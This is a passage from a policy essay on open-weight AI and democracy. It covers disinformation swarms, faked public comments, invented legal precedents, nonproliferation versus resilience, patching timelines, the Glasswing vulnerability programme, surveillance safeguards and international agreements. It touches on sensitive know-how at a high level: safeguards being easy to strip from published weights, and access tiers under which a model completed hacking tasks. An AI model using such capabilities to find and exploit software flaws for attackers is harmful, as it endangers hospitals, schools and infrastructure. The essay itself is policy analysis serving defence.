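The paper presents these harms as possible, with much less evidence that they are happening. It mentions faked recordings and images in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. It also describes the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites that repeat the same articles across hundreds of addresses. Few people visit these sites, so the articles are probably meant to be picked up by programs that collect text for training AI.

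The closest precedent, Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, is fairly reassuring. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the Russians also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held back human operators. That is true, but a campaign still has to reach people who might change their minds. Cheaper posts will mostly reach the same 1 percent unless the AI is also better at finding an audience.

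*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, is more cautious. Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence yet that fully autonomous swarms are operating at scale, and they expect teams of people and AI to come first. In one state-backed campaign, propagandists published more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

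Open-weight models probably matter more for swarms of fake accounts than for long conversations with voters. Experiments show that small ones running on ordinary hardware make it cheaper to write short political posts in the voice of an invented character, though nobody has tested them in a real campaign. Writing these posts takes so little ability that models published years ago may be good enough. But a swarm also needs thousands of accounts, and social media companies can look for groups of accounts that act together, whichever model writes the posts. This defense is much weaker in private messaging groups, where a lot of campaigning takes place in countries such as Ghana and Nigeria.

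Africa shows how much the effect could depend on local conditions. Only about 36 percent of people in the region used the internet in 2025, and radio was still the most common source of news, which limits how many people a swarm could reach directly. However, the people who are online include many of the journalists, politicians and teachers whom others listen to, and they might repeat a false story on the radio, where no online correction would follow it. In Ethiopia, the state itself organises online campaigns, and making a state stronger would not protect people from a swarm run by that state.

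Fear of manipulation can also disrupt an election. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, citing irregularities in a campaign that took place largely on TikTok. AI played at most a minor part. Supporters of the ruling thought the court had saved the election from foreign interference, while critics thought it had overruled millions of voters on thin evidence. If people expect AI swarms everywhere, losing candidates will find it easier to demand that results be annulled.

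### Fake letters and careless filings

Public offices had trouble with automated comments before modern AI. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry generated 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student produced another 7.7 million with simple software.

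Language models make fakes harder to spot. In 2019, the Harvard student Max Weiss used GPT-2, an early open-weight model, to write 1,001 comments on a plan to change Idaho's health programme for poor people. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people trying to tell them from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss afterwards told the officials what he had done. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner later sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, a hosted model. The legislators answered the GPT-3 emails only about two percentage points less often than the students' emails.

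These were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that officials are easy to fool but not how often anyone does it. The volume of comments could quickly become a problem. At five minutes each, 10,000 comments take about 830 hours to read, and a million would keep 42 people busy for a year. Officials can use AI to sort them, but a thousand letters may no longer show that a thousand people cared enough to write, because one person with a computer could have produced them all.

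Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has catalogued hundreds of court cases around the world in which lawyers, or people representing themselves, relied on precedents that an AI had invented. Judges and opposing lawyers waste time looking for these precedents. But the catalogue counts only careless filings that a court noticed, so it can't show whether AI has increased the total number of cases. Hammond's forecast of overwhelmed courts depends on such an increase.

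Publishing weights makes little difference here, because people can already have any hosted chatbot write a complaint or a legal brief. Companies could hardly forbid that without also turning away people with good reason to complain.

### AI that helps people take part

Someone who has wrongly lost a benefit may give up because the appeal form is too complicated. If AI helps that person appeal, the office gets more work, but the system is doing what it should. So a rise in complaints is not in itself evidence of harm.

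Researchers could tell the difference by looking at how many complaints succeed. Suppose an office used to receive 10,000 complaints a year and upheld 30 percent. If it now receives 20,000 and still upholds 30 percent, AI has helped another 3,000 people with good cases. If it upholds only 15 percent, the total is still 3,000, and the extra complaints have helped nobody. Many offices already publish these figures, so the research would be cheap.

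AI can also improve political discussion. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave some people in divisive online conversations an assistant that suggested better wording for their messages. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views. Participants' positions on the policy did not change.

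In a larger study in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind had an AI read the opinions of people in small British groups and draft a statement for each group that all its members might accept. Participants preferred the AI's drafts to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The advantage is modest, but the AI could do the same for thousands of groups at once.

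Other projects have less evidence behind them. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* gives voters ready-made instructions for existing chatbots, so that they can ask about candidates at whatever level suits them. It warns that the chatbots may be biased or invent facts. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook in which one contributor suggests that AI could turn ordinary people's experiences into the kind of argument that officials listen to. Educated people already know how to make such arguments, so the benefit could go mainly to people who don't.

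Most of these tools could run on either open or closed models, though a tenants' group fighting a government or an AI company would be safer with a model its opponent can't switch off. Open models also make it easier for a charity to offer a free assistant.

People should not hand all of their political participation over to an AI assistant, however good it is. Citizens who argue with their opponents sometimes learn to consider those opponents' interests. If everyone sent an AI agent instead, the agents might find the same compromise, but the people would learn nothing about one another and might not see why they should accept it. Someone on the losing side would also find it difficult to check how a complicated model reached its answer, whereas anyone can understand a count of votes.

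### Whether AI explains the decline of democracy

Democracy has been in decline. Just over a quarter of the world's people now live in a democracy, and about twice as many countries are moving towards autocracy as towards democracy. These figures alone don't show whether the spread of AI has contributed.

The timing is wrong, though. Our World in Data, using ratings by the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, found that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.3 billion in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the very end of November 2022, so most of the fall came before language models were in wide use. Much of it was also due to a single country. V-Dem has classed India, with its 1.4 billion people, as an electoral autocracy since the late 2010s, meaning that it holds elections but not sufficiently free and fair ones. (The size of the decline is itself in dispute.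 The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little sign of it in more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections.)

Leaders in Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela won elections and then used lawyers and loyal majorities to take over courts, broadcasters and electoral commissions. They did not need AI to do this. Social media, which uses an older kind of AI to choose what people see, may have helped some of them, but open-weight language models played no part.

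This does not prove that AI is harmless now. It could speed up a decline that began for other reasons, or make it harder to reverse. Its effect would be very hard to isolate because chatbots reached nearly every country within a couple of years, leaving no comparable group without them. Researchers could compare places where people took up AI quickly with places where they took it up slowly, but rich, well-educated countries tend to adopt it faster, and democracy has long been safer there. A more promising approach is to look for changes that only AI would cause, such as a jump in fake comments to public offices, and then see whether trust or turnout falls where they occur.

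## Policies that democracies could use and how far they have been tested

Governments will have to choose policies long before researchers can say how much AI harms elections or public offices. Each policy can be judged by whether it still works once a model's weights are public, how much it restricts liberty, and whether anyone has tried something like it. Improving defences does best by these criteria, but it depends on thousands of hospitals, schools and software projects doing the work.

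| Policy | Once weights are public | Cost in liberty | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous models from spreading | Affects only later models | Small for a delay of months, large for a permanent ban | Short delays only |
| Strengthening society's defences | Works | Mostly small | Yes, against older dangers |
| Giving defenders the best models first | Works for flaws they fix in time | Small, though a company chooses who gets access | Since April 2026 |
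| Monitoring | Works where an attacker must buy or connect to something | Depends on the design and the courts | Yes, with serious abuses |
| International agreement | Affects later models and shared defences | Depends on the terms | For AI, mostly declarations without penalties |

### Keeping dangerous abilities from spreading

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, set out a plan for denying dangerous AI to terrorists. They call it nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear policy. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard their models' weights against thieves, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. Once somebody publishes a model's weights, guarding them no longer helps, the safeguards are easy to remove, and tracking chips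 affects only people who need a lot of them.

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, objects in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the plan tries to control abilities that keep getting cheaper. She accepts that governments can watch the frontier, because frontier models need enormous data centres, but argues that a terrorist needs only a fixed level of ability, such as enough to break into a power grid. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how fast the cost of a fixed ability can fall. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. At this rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in six years.

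A government that began by watching a few large companies would therefore end up watching small businesses and then individuals. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer a way to judge how much a policy restricts liberty. They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and harder to justify, if it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The order that switched off Fable 5 arguably did all three. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that such powers tend to grow. Governments built the nuclear controls once, but criminals will be able to use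 other digital technologies after AI, and governments could extend the powers to those too.

Denial also requires a lot from rival states. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing would have to stop its companies from publishing models above an agreed level of ability, protect those models' weights from theft, and let others check that it was doing so. It has some reason to agree, since criminals and dissidents can use published models in China too, but it would lose customers and influence abroad. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang separately propose that great powers deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. That might slow a race, but sabotage can't retrieve a model that has already been published.

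Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* presents essays on whether the United States and China could coordinate against AI misuse by people outside government. The essays are by members of an unofficial dialogue between the two countries that has met since 2019.

Delaying the spread of AI briefly is much easier than preventing it permanently. Companies already keep their best models on their own servers for months before anyone publishes a model that matches them, and Toner wants to preserve this delay. Nobody has shown that a democracy can make the delay permanent for something people can copy, and the attempt to contain encryption suggests that it can't.

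### Preparing for abilities that will spread

Bernardi and colleagues assume that a dangerous AI ability will spread and ask how to reduce the harm. People can avoid some harmful uses, defend against others, and remedy the damage from those that succeed. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its secrets. The company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train them to recognise such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files (defence). It can keep false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are less useful (remedy).

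For an attack on a power grid, the measures include international help with prosecutions, AI that finds and fixes flaws, backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the grid. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as ideas and don't estimate how well each would work. Similar measures have worked against older dangers. Speed limits and road safety campaigns, for instance, helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain. But society took decades to act on the harms of smoking after people understood them, and it will have much less time to adapt to AI.

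Toner calls the time between when people can see that a dangerous ability is coming and when anyone can download a model that has it an "adaptation buffer". Governments can lengthen it by delaying the model's publication or forecasting abilities earlier. For biology, Toner suggests using the time to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and develop vaccines that work against many viruses.

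Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. The later laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices little help, suggests that her warning was early. An early warning does little harm because the same measures protect people from natural outbreaks. Toner worries more about warnings that come too late. She is not optimistic about our chances if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive within a few years.

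Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic. They first argued for resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their best precedent is automated bug-finding software. For years, free programs have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems best. The early internet is a less encouraging precedent, because teenagers brought down major shopping sites before companies learned to protect them.

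This precedent is weaker than it looks, because attackers using older bug-finding programs mostly still had to work out how to exploit a flaw, while current models can carry out much of an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices are at real risk.

They also explain well why governments neglect resilience. Building resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the American government has become bad at all of these. Restricting a few AI companies takes only an order from the executive. A democracy could therefore end up with intrusive controls because it was too disorganised to carry out milder ones.

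### What defenders could do in six months

Suppose that on 1 January a hosted model becomes able to find and exploit serious flaws in most common software, and that on 1 July anyone can download a model that does the same. That six-month gap is close to recent estimates of how far downloadable models lag behind hosted ones in hacking.

Somebody has to find each flaw, check that it is real, write a fix (a patch) and get users to install it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives defenders early access to its strongest hacking models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that developers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. By convention, users then have about 45 days to install the patch before the finder publishes the details. At that pace, if checking takes a month, the whole process would take about 89 days. To close a flaw by July, defenders would therefore have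 to find it by early April.

Large software companies could fix many flaws in that time. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's model. Other businesses used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could work that fast mostly because they were fixing their own code. Browsers, phones and cloud services largely update themselves, so most of their users would be protected by July.

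Free software that volunteers maintain would take longer to fix, and much of the internet depends on it. If a project received 300 genuine reports on 1 January and its volunteers could fix five a week, they would fix 130 by July and leave 170 open. Paying for enough skilled help to double the rate would leave only 40 open. Governments could pay for this help, as could companies that use the software for free.

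Hospitals, schools and water companies don't write most of their software, but they have to install the patches. A hospital must first make sure that an update won't stop a scanner from working. Governments can set deadlines for patching. In 2021 the American cybersecurity agency ordered federal civilian departments to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, and usually gave them two weeks for new flaws. A school with no technical staff would also need someone to install the patches.

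Some flaws would remain in July. The maker of an old medical device may have gone out of business, and a power station may be unable to update its controls until the next planned shutdown. Organisations that run such machines could disconnect them from the internet, keep backups and practise working by hand. Six months is enough to do this at the most important sites, but probably not everywhere. Patches also would not stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

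Patches also put anyone slow to install them at risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Criminals who buy resold access to the hosted model would not have to wait until July. By July, a better hosted model would probably have found flaws that January's model missed, so defenders would have to fix each new batch before open-weight models caught up again.

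### Giving defenders a head start

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 that people should speed up the development of technologies that favour defence over attack. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and prefers defences that people can use without relying on a central authority, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air. These defences take away little liberty and still work when an attacker already has a model's weights.

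Protective technology is hard to fund. Nielsen points out that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to make it profitable. Someone who pays for a safer internet also protects people who pay nothing, so markets supply too little safety. Nielsen suggests taxing AI companies for the harm they cause, including harm from open models they release, which would give them a reason to test models before publishing them. But the tax would have to account for the large public benefits open models can also bring, and an anonymous group with no money could publish a model without paying anything.

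Glasswing tests a more centralised version of the idea. It began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's later figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The company puts the number of serious flaws so far at more than 33,000, and thinks this is an undercount because only some partners supplied survey data.

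Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. In free software, where outsiders can follow the results, most flaws have not got that far. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, gives these figures from Anthropic's own records for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws Anthropic reported to developers | 5,087 |
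| Flaws for which developers had published a patch | 629 |

After seven months, developers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, puts the number of fixes at only 217 and calls the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen shows that this count leaves out patches whose developers never replied to Anthropic. Neither count includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed privately in their own products. These private fixes may be the programme's greatest success, but outsiders can't check them. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained about the secrecy in May (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

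VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But a successful programme would also produce a very low number, because attackers cannot use a flaw that defenders fixed before they found it. Comparing these flaws with similar ones that stayed unpatched would help show which explanation is right.

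Human attention has become the main limit on dealing with the software flaws that AI finds. The developer of curl, a program that transfers data on a vast number of devices, spent hours checking five flaws that the model had labelled as confirmed, and found only one minor weakness. In another analysis, Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as serious, while the developers agreed on only 51.3 percent. A volunteer with a long queue can't put the worst flaws first if nearly all of them are rated serious. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search that checks every flaw before reporting it, and says that developers have fixed the flaws in 80 percent of its 120 reports. By contrast, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic service that sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them.

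Deadlines for fixing flaws are also getting shorter. From 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before the company publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) explains that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. VulnCheck's figures are consistent with this, as the number of duplicates in Anthropic's records rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. The shorter deadlines will push developers who can meet them to patch sooner, but attackers may read about flaws that developers have not patched in time.

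Giving defenders a head start also lets a private company decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic now offers vetted security teams three levels of access. In its own test, the lowest level blocked 46 of 50 hacking tasks, while the middle level blocked none and the model completed 34. Safety at the higher levels therefore depends largely on choosing the right people. An opposition newspaper or a small country's health service might need the same help as a bank but find it harder to get.

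### Monitoring without exposing private life

Defences will miss some attackers, so governments will also want to look for them. Nielsen asks whether engineers could build "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic dangers while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have now. He uses "provably" to mean very strong safeguards, not a mathematical proof. Most existing surveillance has had little outside oversight and rarely divides the work among bodies with different motives, and he is encouraged by how much room this leaves for improvement. He has not yet worked out a design.

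Some narrower systems already exist. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic offers businesses automated monitoring for misuse and promises not to retain their data. This works only on the company's own servers, so monitoring purchases is more useful once a model's weights are public. The service SecureDNA compares encrypted DNA orders with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences, so it can flag a dangerous order without reading the harmless ones. It works regardless of which AI model the customer used, or whether they used one at all.

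Encryption can hide data that a scanning system doesn't need to see, but people still choose what the system looks for. In 2021 Apple announced software that would check photos on people's phones against known images of child abuse before the photos reached its servers, and alert the company only after about 30 matches. Critics replied that a government could demand that Apple add other images, such as political posters. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. Software that searched private computers for forbidden AI models would have the same weakness, and it would have to run on everyone's machine.

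Courts and legislatures would therefore have to keep the list short. The American programme that collected the phone records of nearly everyone in the country suggests that they can, but slowly. It began in 2001, and a secret court approved it from 2006. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a related programme because the people suing could not prove that the government was watching them. Four months later, Edward Snowden leaked documents that revealed the phone programme. An official oversight board then found no case in which the phone programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it, and Congress ended the bulk collection in June.

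The institutions eventually worked, but about 14 years late and only after someone broke the law to inform the public. A monitoring system for AI could do better if the law that created it made its purpose public, let ordinary people challenge it without proving that it had targeted them, and set an expiry date. Expiry dates sometimes work, as in 2020, when the law behind the phone programme lapsed because Congress failed to renew it.

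Dividing control among several bodies would also help, provided that they are independent. If each of three independent bodies had a 10 percent chance of agreeing to an abuse, all three would agree once in a thousand times. But if one leader appointed all three, the chance might be close to 10 percent. The two agencies that would have shared the Clipper chip's keys, for example, both answered to the president. These protections are reasonable in a country with independent courts, but they would do little where the ruling party has already taken over the courts.

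### An agreement between states

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to adopt a Manchester Compact. The compact would cover independent checks, human oversight, beneficial uses, and the disclosure of risks and incidents (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). For open-weight models, the checks would matter most before publication. Incident reports would still be useful afterwards, because defenders everywhere could learn from them what to fix.

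The G20 includes the United States, China, France and the European Union, so nearly all the leading developers are in member countries. But its declarations are not binding. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain has no general AI law, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come first.

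An agreement to delay publication would be easy to check, since anyone can see when a company posts a model. It would be easier to check than the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors and which the Soviet Union signed while running a huge secret weapons programme. But no penalty can undo the publication of a model, so the agreement would have to give each country a strong reason to wait.

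One capable state that stayed out of an agreement could cancel most of its benefit. If every country except China had stopped publishing new models, people could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December. The other countries would have given up their own open models without gaining any time. As training gets cheaper, more countries will be able to undermine an agreement. If each country had a 95 percent chance of complying for a decade, independently of the others, the chance that all of them complied would be 86 percent for three countries and 60 percent for ten.

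States might stay out of a coalition because they fear what its members will do with their lead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which a coalition of democracies builds AI so powerful that the coalition could become a world government. Countries left outside might steal the AI's weights, neglect safety in order to catch up, or attack the coalition's data centres. The note recommends giving these countries large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, but leans against giving authoritarian governments much formal power. It presents these conclusions as tentative.

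Members of a publication agreement could make a similar offer and give outsiders cheap access to hosted models in return for restraint. Many governments would distrust the offer, because in June 2026 Washington cut off two hosted models worldwide with a single letter. The offer would be more credible if several countries ran the models and none could withdraw them alone, but then they could not withdraw a dangerous model quickly.

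If the holdout refused every offer, the members would still have their defences. Patching a computer in a Leeds hospital makes it safer whatever China decides. Screening DNA orders is more vulnerable to a holdout, because an attacker could buy from a supplier in a country that doesn't require screening, and customs officers can't tell a dangerous sequence from a harmless one by inspecting the package.
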